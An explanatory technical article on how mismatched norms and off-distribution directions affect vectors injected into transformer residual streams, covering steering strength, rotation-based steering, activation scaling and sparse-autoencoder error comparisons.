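# Norm and distribution mismatch when internal states are fed back into language models

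## How a vector's length and direction affect a transformer

A language model computes with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Many research techniques take a vector from a model, or build a new one, and put it where the model ordinarily has a vector of another kind. Some researchers add a vector that represents a concept to make that concept more prominent in the output. Others copy an internal state from one run into another to learn what it does, or feed a model's last internal state back in as its next input without first turning it into a word. The inserted vector may be far longer or shorter than the vectors normally found in that place, which is a norm mismatch (a vector's norm is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries). It may also point in a direction that the model's own vectors never do, which is a distribution mismatch. Either mismatch can change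 the model's behaviour, and researchers can easily attribute the change to the vector's meaning when its length caused it.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its input embedding, in a learned table. A stack of layers then revises the vector at each position in the text. Each layer has two sublayers. Attention carries information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at a position into a probability for every token that could come next.

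A transformer adds each sublayer's output to the vector the sublayer started from. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it is the input embedding plus all sublayer outputs so far. Whatever a sublayer adds stays in the sum unless a later one cancels it. The stream's value at one position and one layer is called an activation, or hidden state, and has from a few hundred entries in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one.

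Before a sublayer works on the state, the model rescales it. The usual method is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper form of an older normalisation step. It divides each entry by the root mean square of all $n$ entries, then multiplies it by a learned weight $g_i$, the gain:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = \frac{h_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}\, g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2}$$

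RMSNorm divides a state $h$ by its root mean square, which is the norm of $h$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries in $h$. If $h$ becomes a hundred times longer, its root mean square also grows a hundredfold, so the quotient stays the same. RMSNorm therefore preserves the direction of a state but not its length.

Where the model applies this step matters a great deal. In a pre-norm model, each sublayer performs the update

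$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{Sublayer}(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$$

Each sublayer works from a normalised copy of the vector, but the model adds the sublayer's output to the original, which it doesn't normalise until after the last layer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) gives these equations for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, and most problems with inserted vectors follow from them.

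### Why states grow longer with depth

Adding vectors to a sum usually lengthens it. If every output has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, then by Pythagoras the sum of $L$ outputs has length $\sqrt{L}$, so 64 outputs make a vector of length 8. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives the same figure for independent random outputs. Outputs that point partly along the stream lengthen it faster. To hold the norm steady, layers would have to keep adding outputs that point partly against it. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that this is unlikely to happen consistently in a space with so many dimensions.

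Training makes the growth steeper. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, trained models with normalisation in different places and tracked the variance of the hidden states, which grows with the square of their typical size. In pre-norm models, the variance rose roughly linearly with depth at the start of training and exponentially later on. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, also found exponential growth in GPT2-XL, an older 48-layer model. Its norm rose by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, nearly a fivefold increase in total. The exception was the marker that opens the text, whose norm rose sharply in the first layers. In some other models, the norm even fell over some layers. Heimersheim and Turner guess that the norm grows because a layer has no access to the state's true length, which makes it easier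 to outweigh old content with slightly larger new content than to cancel it.

Layer outputs grew roughly in proportion to the residual stream in GPT2-XL, but not in Llama 3.1 70B. There, Csordás and colleagues found that the length of each layer's output relative to the stream was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and partly recovered in the last few layers. They point to weight decay as an explanation. This standard training penalty on large weights discourages late layers from producing outputs long enough to match the stream's growth.

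A hidden state's length, or norm, seems to carry little of its meaning. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained linear classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the hidden states of seven models. Classifiers given only a state's direction did about as well as those given the whole state, while those given only its norm stayed near chance. The norm does affect how easily a state changes direction. Figliolia and Millidge point out that a layer output that barely turns a long state can completely change the direction of a short one.

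### Adding a vector

An experimenter can inject a vector $v$ into a running model by adding it to the existing state ($h \leftarrow h + v$) or by replacing the state with it ($h \leftarrow v$). Steering adds a steering vector, a direction that makes some concept or behaviour stronger or weaker. Activation patching replaces a state with one copied from another run, and methods that feed in a vector where an input embedding should go also use replacement. Length and direction mismatches can arise with either addition or replacement, but the arithmetic differs between the two.

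The stream's norm depends on the model and layer, so an added vector's length matters mainly in proportion to the norm of the state it is added to. This ratio is the vector's relative strength $r$. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) sets it explicitly, by multiplying a vector of length 1 by the median norm of the states at that layer and by a chosen strength between 0.25 and 4. The paper also converts an earlier experiment to this scale. That experiment added a vector of length 5 at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where typical states have a norm of about 2.5, so the relative strength was about 2. At a layer where states had a norm of 50, the same vector would have had a relative strength of 0.1.

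If the added vector $v$ is at right angles to the state $h$, the two are the short sides of a right triangle and the new state $h+v$ is the long side. The new state's norm is $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ times the old one, where $r = \|v\|/\|h\|$, and its direction has turned by $\arctan(r)$. These formulas are nearly exact for a random $v$. In a model such as OLMo 3 32B, whose states have 5,120 entries, a random vector is typically within one degree of a right angle to the state.

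| Relative strength $r$ | Turn | Norm multiplied by | Old state's share after rescaling | Added vector's share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14° | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 63° | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 76° | 4.12 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 83° | 8.06 | 0.12 | 0.99 |

The last two columns give the cosine and sine of the angle by which the state turns. These describe the next sublayer's input after RMSNorm has brought the sum back to standard size, but before the gains stretch some coordinates and shrink others. The turning levels off as strength increases. The first unit of strength turns the state by 45 degrees, while going from 4 to 8 adds only another 7. At high strength, raising $r$ therefore mostly reduces the share of everything else in the input. Going from 2 to 4, for example, adds only about 8%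 more of the concept, while the old state, with everything the model had worked out about the text at that position, drops to little more than half its previous share.

An addition at $r = 4$ also makes the state about four times too long, so outputs of ordinary length from later layers turn it about a quarter as much as they should.

The vectors $v$ and $h$ need not be at right angles. If their cosine is $c$, adding $v$ changes the norm by a factor of $\sqrt{1+r^2+2rc}$, so a vector that points against the state can shorten it, to zero if $c=-1$ and $r=1$. A perturbation can include such an opposing component by accident. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) noticed that earlier work had perturbed each state along the difference between another state and the original, so every perturbation included a negative multiple of the original. These perturbations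 changed the output more than perturbations of equal length that left the original state out.

### Replacing a state

If a state inserted into the model is 100 times too long, RMSNorm rescales it, so the next sublayer receives the same input as it would from a vector of the right length in the same direction. The sublayer's output is therefore normal too, and adding it to the residual stream barely changes the direction of the inserted state. For example, an output half as long as a normal state, added at right angles, would turn a normal state by 27 degrees but the inserted state by 0.3 degrees, because the output is 0.5% as long as the inserted state.

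Each sublayer's output barely changes the state. Sixty-four such outputs, all orthogonal, would sum to a vector four times the normal length, which is still only 4% of the inserted vector's length. In practice, later layers write longer vectors, but the state changes little until their sum is comparable in length to the inserted vector, which may never happen. The model may therefore base its final prediction on something very close to the inserted vector. The excess length does not directly affect other positions, because attention also uses normalised copies, but those positions miss any information that the inserted position failed to compute.

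A state 100 times too short fails in the opposite way. The next sublayer still receives it at full size, but the sublayer's output is 50 times longer than the state it is added to, so almost none of the inserted direction remains in the stream after one step. Very close to zero, RMSNorm also stops being scale-invariant, because implementations include a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Farazi, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Gate Always Closes* that the first RMSNorm amplifies small changes to near-zero inserted tokens by a factor of about 316, an effect that disappears once the tokens grow slightly longer.

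Some models also normalise what a sublayer puts out:

$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{Sublayer}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)))$$

Kim and colleagues call this arrangement Peri-LN. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 among the models that use it, and OLMo 2 also normalises its sublayer outputs. The second normalisation limits how strongly a sublayer reacts to an unusual direction. In a plain pre-norm model, an odd input can produce an oversized output. When Heimersheim and Turner fed random vectors of standard size to the MLPs of GPT2-XL, the outputs were much longer than those for real states. Output normalisation would cut them back to the usual length. It does not fix an overlong state, because nothing shortens the stream itself. If the inserted state is 100 times the usual length, a normalised output half as long as a usual state still changes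 it by only half a percent.

It also slows the growth of the stream, since each sublayer adds a roughly constant amount of variance, so a vector moved from one layer to another is less likely to have a length far from what is typical at the new layer. Across prompts, however, Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms vary far more in Gemma-2-9B than in Llama and Qwen models at most layers, so any single reference length fits Gemma-2-9B less well.

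A length that is normal in one family of models may be far off in another, because designs scale the stream differently. The original transformer normalised the stream after every addition, so an overlong vector would enter one sublayer at full length and then be rescaled. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the stream by the square root of the number of outputs added so far. This keeps the norm level with depth, but it shrinks old content and new output equally, so their proportions are the same as in a plain sum. *LayerRoPE* (2026) surveys half a dozen such remedies for norm growth.

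### Why the right length is not enough

The obvious fix is norm matching, which divides the vector by its own norm and then multiplies it by the norm usual in that place. The usual norm can be defined in different ways. Farazi and colleagues use the norm of the average text embedding, which is smaller than the average norm of the text embeddings because the embeddings point in different directions. *Fill the GAP* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a running average of the norms of the current question's image embeddings. The benefit of matching also varies. Farazi and colleagues had inserted vectors 36 times too long, which made the model's text collapse, and matching prevented this. In *Fill the GAP*, the norms of the reused final states and the image embeddings differed by a factor of nearly five, and correcting this raised accuracy by one or two points.

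For addition, the counterpart is to turn the state without lengthening it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, do this with

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\lVert a\rVert\, \frac{d_\perp}{\lVert d_\perp\rVert}$$

where $a$ is the state, $\alpha$ the angle of the turn and $d_\perp$ the part of the chosen direction at right angles to $a$. If $\alpha = \arctan(r)$ and the added vector is at right angles to the state, the result points exactly where addition at relative strength $r$ would have sent it, at the original length. With length out of the picture, direction still mattered enormously. For small angles the later layers hardly responded to any direction, a flat stretch that researchers call an activation plateau. Beyond it, the most sensitive directions moved the output up to about 70 times as much as the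 least sensitive ones. The measure here was KL divergence, which gauges how far one probability distribution over next tokens lies from another.

This is partly because a model's states occupy only a small, oddly shaped part of the space available to them. The natural distribution is the set of states, with their frequencies, that a model produces on ordinary inputs. A state is off-distribution if the model would almost never produce it on such inputs. For example, if states had just two coordinates that always rose and fell together, (5, 5) and (−5, −5) could be common, but the model would never produce (5, −5), even though it has the same norm and each entry is ordinary on its own. Real states have thousands of coordinates with correlations like this, and a random vector lacks them. In Heimersheim and Turner's test, random vectors of standard size activated about four times as many MLP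 neurons as real states did.

Lee and Heimersheim tested how much the correlations between a state's components matter. Using about two million tokens of web text, they shifted the layer-6 states of GPT-2 small by equal lengths in different kinds of random direction. Differences between two artificial states with the same mean and correlations as real states changed the next-token probabilities considerably more than directions drawn uniformly from the whole space. Differences between two real states had only slightly more effect than the artificial ones. In this layer of GPT-2 small, correlations therefore account for most of the difference in effect between a random shift and a realistic one.

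Fixed weights on the coordinates and their correlations probably do not fully determine how a model responds to a push. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared pushes towards one concept, such as gender or wealth, with pushes towards a blend of two. If such weights fully determined the response, an exponent in their fit would equal 2. It was about 2 for random directions but about 2.3 for concept directions across six models, so a blend needed a harder push than the weights would predict. Even with realistic correlations, a random direction is therefore an imperfect substitute for a concept direction.

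Natural states can also lie along curves, which correlations describe badly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and moved the model's state from one answer towards another. Moving the state in a straight line led to outputs far from any the model produces without intervention. Moving it along a path fitted to the natural states gave outputs much closer to normal. If the states for the seven days lay on a ring, the straight line from Monday to Thursday would cut across the empty middle, and the states along it would be too short as well as off the ring.

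Rubin and colleagues caution that equal relative strength does not guarantee equal disruption, and in their results the effect depended heavily on the injection layer. They altered the states of one sentence out of nine in OLMo 3 32B and asked the model to pick the altered sentence. At relative strength 4, the model was right 89.6% of the time when they injected at layer 0 and 37.7% when they injected at layer 6.

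A conclusion drawn from injecting a vector should still hold when the experimenter controls the vector's length and placement. The experimenter can test this by matching the norm, moving the injection to other layers and positions, and repeating it with a random vector of the same norm (a random-direction control), preferably one with realistic correlations. If the random vector produces the same effect, the effect is not evidence about the original vector's meaning.

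## Steering vectors and the choice of strength

To make a steering vector, an experimenter needs two sets of texts, one that shows some quality, such as positive sentiment, and one that lacks it. The model reads both sets while the experimenter records its activations at some layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

Features the two sets share, such as the prompt format, largely cancel out, but any other systematic difference between them stays in $v$. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared a model's states just before it declined a question with its states just before it made up an answer. The difference between the averages pointed partly towards words such as "current" and "present", which concern the date rather than declining.

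Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023, using the difference between a contrasting pair of prompts. In the same year, Panickssery and colleagues averaged such differences over many pairs and called the method contrastive activation addition. As *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes current practice, experimenters compute a candidate vector for each layer and token position, then choose one. While the model generates text, they add the vector with a coefficient $k$:

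$$h \leftarrow h + k\,v$$

### Setting the strength

The coefficient $k$ is hard to interpret without knowing how $v$ was scaled. Some experimenters first scale $v$ to length 1, so $k$ is the length of the added vector. Others keep the raw difference, so $k = 1$ moves a state by the average gap between the two sets.

Even with vectors of norm 1, the effect depends on the norm of the states. At the points where Kazei injected vectors, the mean norm was 1,640 in Qwen3-1.7B, 326 in Gemma 2 2B and 39 in Llama 3.2 3B. An added vector of norm 300 therefore has a relative strength of 0.18 in Qwen, 0.92 in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama. If it is at right angles to the state, it turns the state by 10, 43 and 83 degrees respectively. Layers of a single model can also differ, because norms usually grow with depth.

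The remedy is to set the relative strength $r$ first and compute the coefficient from it. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) multiply $r$ by the average norm of activations on held-out text. They observed that a steering vector often has to be about as long as the state, or longer, to work.

The average norm depends on which token positions are included. Aparin and Gaintseva measured norms three quarters of the way through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At the last token of each prompt, the standard deviation was 7% of the mean. Over all prompt tokens it was 479%, largely because the first token's state has a far larger norm than the rest. If an experimenter includes first tokens in the average, the resulting steering strength may be much too large for all the other tokens.

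### Turning a state and lengthening it

Adding a vector changes a state's direction and its length together, so a sweep over $k$ can't show which change altered the output. Aparin and Gaintseva separated them. Let $s$ be the steering vector scaled to length 1, and let $u$ be a vector of length 1 along the part of $h$ at right angles to $s$. The steered state is then

$$h' = \beta\,\lVert h\rVert\left(\gamma\, s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\; u\right)$$

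Here $\gamma$ is the cosine between the new state and the steering direction, which the paper calls the concept score, and $\beta$ is the new state's length as a multiple of the old state's. The paper compares six methods that differ in how they set $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

| Method | What it does | Keeps the norm | Same concept score at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | adds the same vector everywhere | no | no |
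| Rescaled addition | adds it, then restores the old length | yes | no |
| Matched addition | chooses $k$ for each token to reach $\gamma$ | no | yes |
| Spherical steering | rotates each state until it reaches $\gamma$ | yes | yes |
| Fixed rotation | rotates each state by the same angle | yes | no |
| Scaled spherical steering | rotates to $\gamma$, then multiplies the length by $\beta$ | no | yes |

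Spherical steering normalises the state, rotates it towards $s$ by the shortest route, and restores the original norm, so $\beta = 1$. Matched addition reaches exactly the same direction by adding $s$ with the coefficient

$$k = \lVert h\rVert\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c\right)$$

where $c$ is the cosine before steering. The two methods differ only in the length of the result.

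Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They built each steering vector from 256 pairs of texts and changed the states at one layer, 75% of the way through the model. Their tasks measured truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They measured damage by accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as the model predicts the text less well.

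The table below gives their average results for scaled spherical steering. The second and third columns apply the formulas above to a state that starts at right angles to the steering direction.

| Concept score $\gamma$ | Relative strength of the matching addition | Norm after that addition | Perplexity, $\beta = 1$ | Perplexity, $\beta = 1.2$ | Task gain, $\beta = 1$ | Task gain, $\beta = 1.2$ |
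|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | ×1.01 | ×1.10 | ×1.12 | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | ×1.05 | ×1.71 | ×1.69 | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | ×1.15 | ×7.98 | ×6.21 | 6.7 points | 7.3 points |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | ×1.40 | ×151.8 | ×83.5 | 3.5 points | 4.8 points |

Raising the concept score from 0.3 to 0.5 improved task performance by about one point and multiplied perplexity by four or five. At 0.7, the gain shrank and the models could barely predict text. The 70-billion-parameter model degraded most, with perplexity 453 times its normal value at the original length.

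Length had little effect on the tasks, but it strongly affected perplexity. At a concept score of 0.7, states lengthened by 20% gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 test runs. The best length may be greater still, because 20% was the largest increase in the sweep and matched addition would lengthen the states by about 40%. At a concept score of 0.1, the original length or one 10% shorter gave the lowest perplexity in 51 of the 70 runs.

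Matched addition also did much less damage than spherical steering at high concept scores, so strict norm preservation is a poor rule for large rotations. Plain addition has the separate problem that one coefficient rotates the states of different tokens by different amounts.

Plain addition turns some tokens' states further than others, and this unevenness may sometimes help. When Aparin and Gaintseva restored the original length after plain addition, the results hardly changed. Fixed rotation, which also preserves length, did far more damage at high strength. They attribute the difference to how far each method turns each token's state. The first token may contribute, since plain addition barely turns its very long state, while fixed rotation turns it as far as any other.

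They suggest that a longer state has more room for information besides the concept. But RMSNorm removes the extra length before the state reaches the next sublayer, so the length can only matter by reducing how much later layers' outputs change the state's direction. That may help, because those layers compute their outputs from an unusual state.

### Rotation with less collateral damage

Many states have the original length and the chosen concept score. Spherical steering picks the one closest to the original state. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look instead for the one that least disturbs the model's other features. They measure the disturbance as

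$$D = (h'-h)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(h'-h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x x^{\top}]$$

where $x$ ranges over activations on ordinary text. A step in a direction where ordinary activations have large components costs more than an equally long step in a direction they rarely use. The method, COAST, starts at the spherical solution and reduces $D$ step by step while holding the length and concept score fixed. If all directions cost the same, the spherical solution is already the best one.

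COAST prefers directions in which natural states hardly vary, so a low $D$ does not make the new state more natural and may make it less typical. The method assumes that the model responds less to changes in these directions, and some evidence supports this. Lee and Heimersheim found that realistic shifts, which follow the directions in which states commonly vary, changed GPT-2's output more than uniformly random shifts of the same length. Aparin and Gaintseva moved spherically steered states about 11 degrees off the shortest route, keeping length and concept score fixed. Perplexity rose by 32% to 43% when the move was along the directions in which states vary most, and by 15% to 21% when it was along random ones.

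The gain over ordinary rotation was small. Averaged over many steering strengths, COAST's accuracy on six general tests was within 0.33 percentage points of spherical steering's in all four models, higher in two and lower in two. Perplexity was equal or slightly lower, and steering success rose in three models and fell in the fourth. Nguyen and colleagues report a much larger advantage over plain addition, up to 20% in accuracy. They compared the methods at equal steering success, whereas Aparin and Gaintseva matched them by angle, so the two results need not conflict.

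In one Qwen model, $D$ also had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on all six tests. Steering strength could explain much of this, because the comparison pools many strengths. Stronger steering raises $D$ and lowers accuracy, so any other measure that grows with strength would show a similar pattern.

### Changing magnitudes alone

Two years earlier, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, had tried steering without adding any vector. They multiplied activations at many places in GPT-2 models by learned numbers:

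$$h \leftarrow (1+a)\,h$$

A positive $a$ strengthens the activation, a value between −1 and 0 weakens it, and a value below −1 reverses it. The values of $a$ were trained to swap the model's preference between a right and a wrong answer, disturb other words as little as possible, and leave most activations unchanged.

On two simple tasks, scaling and learned steering vectors were similarly good at swapping the answers while leaving other words unaffected. Scaling needed far fewer learned parameters, 912 against about 1.46 million in one example. But in a comparison with identical settings, scaling did worse on new prompts, scoring −1.57 against −0.12 for steering vectors (zero is perfect). Both did badly with a new prompt template.

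When Stoehr and colleagues refitted the steering vectors five times, norms changed most in nearly the same places each time, with a rank correlation of 0.979. The rank correlation for changes in direction was only 0.350, so many directions could evidently produce the same effect on these tasks.

These results are compatible with the finding that a state's direction encodes concepts. If an experimenter doubles one layer's output before the model adds it to the residual stream, the sum points more towards that output. Scaling the stream itself preserves its direction at first, but changes how much later layers' outputs can change that direction.

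### Saturation before the final normalisation

If an experimenter adds a vector after the last layer, only the final RMSNorm and the output matrix remain. For a vector $s$ of length 1,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h + k s) \;\to\; \mathrm{RMSNorm}(s) \quad \text{as } k \to \infty$$

Once $s$ dominates the sum, a larger coefficient changes almost nothing, so the effect on the next token must level off.

Kazei tested this in Qwen3-1.7B with 30 questions about recent events that the model had answered wrongly. He added a direction associated with declining to answer, once, at the last prompt token. Without the added direction, 10% of answers began with an opening the model typically uses when it declines, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". At relative strengths of about 0.3, 0.9 and 1.8, the share rose to 50%, 97% and 100%. Over a larger set of questions, the mean cosine between the state and the added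 direction was 0.43, 0.74 and 0.90 at these strengths.

The share of full answers that a judge model counted as declining levelled off much lower (13%, 30% and 30%), because the model often began "As of 2024" and then gave a wrong answer anyway. When Kazei forced the model to begin with "As" without changing its internal states, 37% of the answers declined. Steering therefore did little beyond choosing the first word, and increasing its strength could not make it do more.

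In Gemma 2 2B, Kazei added the vector several layers before the end, and the effect weakened at high strengths instead of levelling off. The model declined in 87% of answers at a relative strength of about 6, but in 67% at 12 and 57% at 25. Later layers processed the altered state, so excess strength could still do harm.

### Effect per unit of distortion

Another way to judge a steering strength is to divide the intended effect by the total change in the model's output. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* for memory injection, a technique for questions that require two facts. They ran the model on one prompt that stated the intermediate fact and another that only implied it. They then multiplied the difference between the two hidden states by a strength $\tau$ and added it to the second run. In Llama-3-8B, the best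 injection raised the average probability of the correct answer from 1.3% to 8.3%.

At $\tau = 1$, the addition turns the second run's state into the first run's. Injection at the final layer reproduced the first run's output almost exactly, and no other layer did better. At higher strengths, the state overshoots the first run's. The table compares the final layer with layer 19, which Pettyjohn and colleagues chose using a lens, a small trained decoder that turns intermediate states into word predictions. Distortion, measured in nats (natural-log units), is the KL divergence between the outputs with and without injection.

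| Strength $\tau$ | Layer | Distortion (nats) | Top token changed | Gain in answer probability per nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 2.48 | 65% | 0.024 |
| 2 | 31 (final) | 3.82 | 77% | 0.013 |
| 4 | 19 | 4.41 | 83% | 0.010 |
| 4 | 31 (final) | 7.41 | 95% | 0.003 |

The total gain is the distortion multiplied by the gain per nat. At the final layer, doubling the steering strength nearly doubled the distortion but cut the total gain from about 5 percentage points to about 2.

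Placement mattered too, though less in the 70-billion-parameter model. In that model, injection at the final layer with $\tau = 4$ also changed the top token in 95% of examples, compared with 85% one layer earlier. The gain per nat was 0.006 at the final layer and 0.008 one layer earlier.

The measure has two weaknesses. Some of the distortion it measures is the change the experimenter wanted. Also, $\tau$ multiplies a difference whose length relative to the state can vary between layers, so the final layer may have been changed more, relative to its state, at the same $\tau$.

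### Projecting steered states back

Luo and colleagues tried to repair steered states instead of limiting the steering strength. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use, on one billion activations from ordinary web text. The diffusion model learned to remove random noise added to these activations. In doing so, it learned which states the language model normally produces, without any assumption that they lie along straight lines.

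The repair mixes the steered state in equal parts with random noise, and the diffusion model then cleans up the result in 20 steps. The noise hides fine detail, which the diffusion model replaces with typical detail, while much of the original content survives. More noise allows a larger correction but loses more content. In a check on unsteered activations, the same process raised the language model's prediction loss by only 0.05.

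The first test of the repair used directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Each direction comes with a description of what it represents, but steering with it often fails to produce matching text. For example, adding a direction that represented terms for scientific testing methods to Llama 8B made the model keep repeating "the determination of the method". With the repair, the model wrote a readable sentence about official testing methods.

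Across 500 directions, the repaired states gave a better trade-off between fluency and the presence of the concept, as scored by another language model. The trade-off improved similarly for three personality traits. For example, with the vector for an "evil" persona, a coefficient of 3 with the repair gave the same fluency as a coefficient of 2 without it. In a separate test on sentiment, the repair helped most when the added vector was longer than the average state.

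Luo and colleagues conclude that unnatural states cause some of the failures that could be blamed on a mismatch between a direction and its description. The repair probably didn't help merely by weakening the steering, because they compared the methods over a range of coefficients. The diffusion model corrects both the length and the direction of the states, so their result doesn't show which of the two caused the failures.

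### A wrong direction or too large a dose

Nonsense from a steered model doesn't show that the vector fails to represent the concept, because too high a steering strength can also cause it. The looping text about "the determination of the method" was broken but on topic, and in Aparin and Gaintseva's tests, the same directions that helped at a concept score of 0.3 ruined the models' predictions at 0.7.

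Reversing the vector helps to tell the two explanations apart, because if opposite directions have the same effect, the size of the push is the likely cause. Kazei tested this in Llama 3.2 3B, with pushes up to nearly eight times the length of the state. On 12 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the judge counted none of the original answers as declining. A push towards declining raised the share to 75%, and a push away from it raised it to 83%. In both cases the model's usual opening words for declining disappeared.

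These results do not show that the direction is bad, because Kazei tested only vectors at least as long as the state in that model. He tested shorter ones in Gemma 2 2B, after longer ones had produced odd openings and, when reversed, stray Cyrillic and French words. At relative strengths of 0.31 and 0.92, the direction made the model decline to answer 30% and 40% of the questions it had got wrong. Two random directions of the same length did this for between 3% and 20%.

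Some steering directions work less well than others, and the differences are easiest to see at low strengths. Kazei compared three directions for making Qwen3-1.7B refuse: one from a classifier, one from a sparse autoencoder, and one he optimised to produce the opening words of a refusal. At a relative strength of 0.12, they produced such an opening on 22%, 40% and 54% of questions, respectively. At 0.91, the figures were 92%, 100% and 100%, so a test at that strength alone would have made the three look almost equally good.

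## Sparse autoencoder errors compared with random errors of equal length

Replacing a model's activation with an approximation adds an error vector to it, much as steering adds a vector, except that the experimenter doesn't choose the error's direction. The best-studied approximations come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2024, SAE errors appeared to disrupt a model several times as much as random errors of the same length. By September, researchers had shown that much of the difference came from the kind of random error used for comparison.

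### How an SAE reconstructs an activation

To approximate an activation $x$, an SAE draws on a large learned dictionary of directions. In the form given by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, it first computes a strength for every direction, then adds the directions up in proportion to their strengths:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

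The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary directions, the $b$ terms are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths in $z$ to zero. The SAE's L0 is the average number of nonzero strengths. Training minimises the squared length of the error $x - \hat{x}$ while keeping L0 low, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ almost never equals $x$.

To test an SAE, the experimenter runs the model on ordinary text, replaces the activation $x$ with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ at one layer, and lets the later layers continue. One measure of the damage is the KL divergence between the next-token predictions with and without the replacement. Another is the rise in cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token.

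### Gurnee's comparison

Wes Gurnee ran this test on GPT-2 small with about two million tokens of web text. For comparison, Gurnee also replaced each activation with a random point at the same distance:

$$x_{\text{random}} = x + \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert\, u$$

where $u$ is a random direction of length 1. The SAE reconstructions raised KL divergence and loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, so it did not depend on errors building up over many positions.

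Gurnee controlled for the norm and found that shrinkage did not explain the gap between SAE errors and random errors. Norm was an obvious possible explanation because the penalty that keeps L0 low in many SAEs also shrinks their reconstructions, while a random error usually lengthens the state. For example, if the error is 30% as long as the state, a random error at right angles to the state makes it 4% longer, but a reconstruction at right angles to its own error is 5% shorter than the state.

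Gurnee called the errors pathological. If they really were, training an SAE to make its errors shorter might not preserve what the model uses.

### Why equal lengths can have unequal effects

A random direction may be a poor comparison because a model's states do not vary equally in all directions (activation space is not isotropic). If most directions do not affect the model's output, most of a random error is harmless. Lee and Heimersheim note that Gurnee had already raised this possibility.

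For a small error $v$, *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* gives an approximation that makes the objection precise. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) puts the cost in KL divergence at

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^{\top} F\, v$$

where the matrix $F$ holds the model's sensitivity to each direction. Suppose a state has only two coordinates, and $F$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An error $(a, b)$ then costs $\tfrac{1}{2}(100a^2 + b^2)$. The table applies this to errors of length 0.1.

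| Error of length 0.1 | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Along the first axis | 0.5 |
| Along the second axis | 0.005 |
| In a uniformly random direction, on average | 0.25 |
| In a random direction with natural proportions, on average | 0.45 |

The last row assumes that natural states vary nine times as far along the first axis as along the second, and that the random errors vary in the same proportion before rescaling. An SAE error along the first axis would then look twice as harmful as a uniformly random error, but only about 11% more harmful than a random error with natural proportions.

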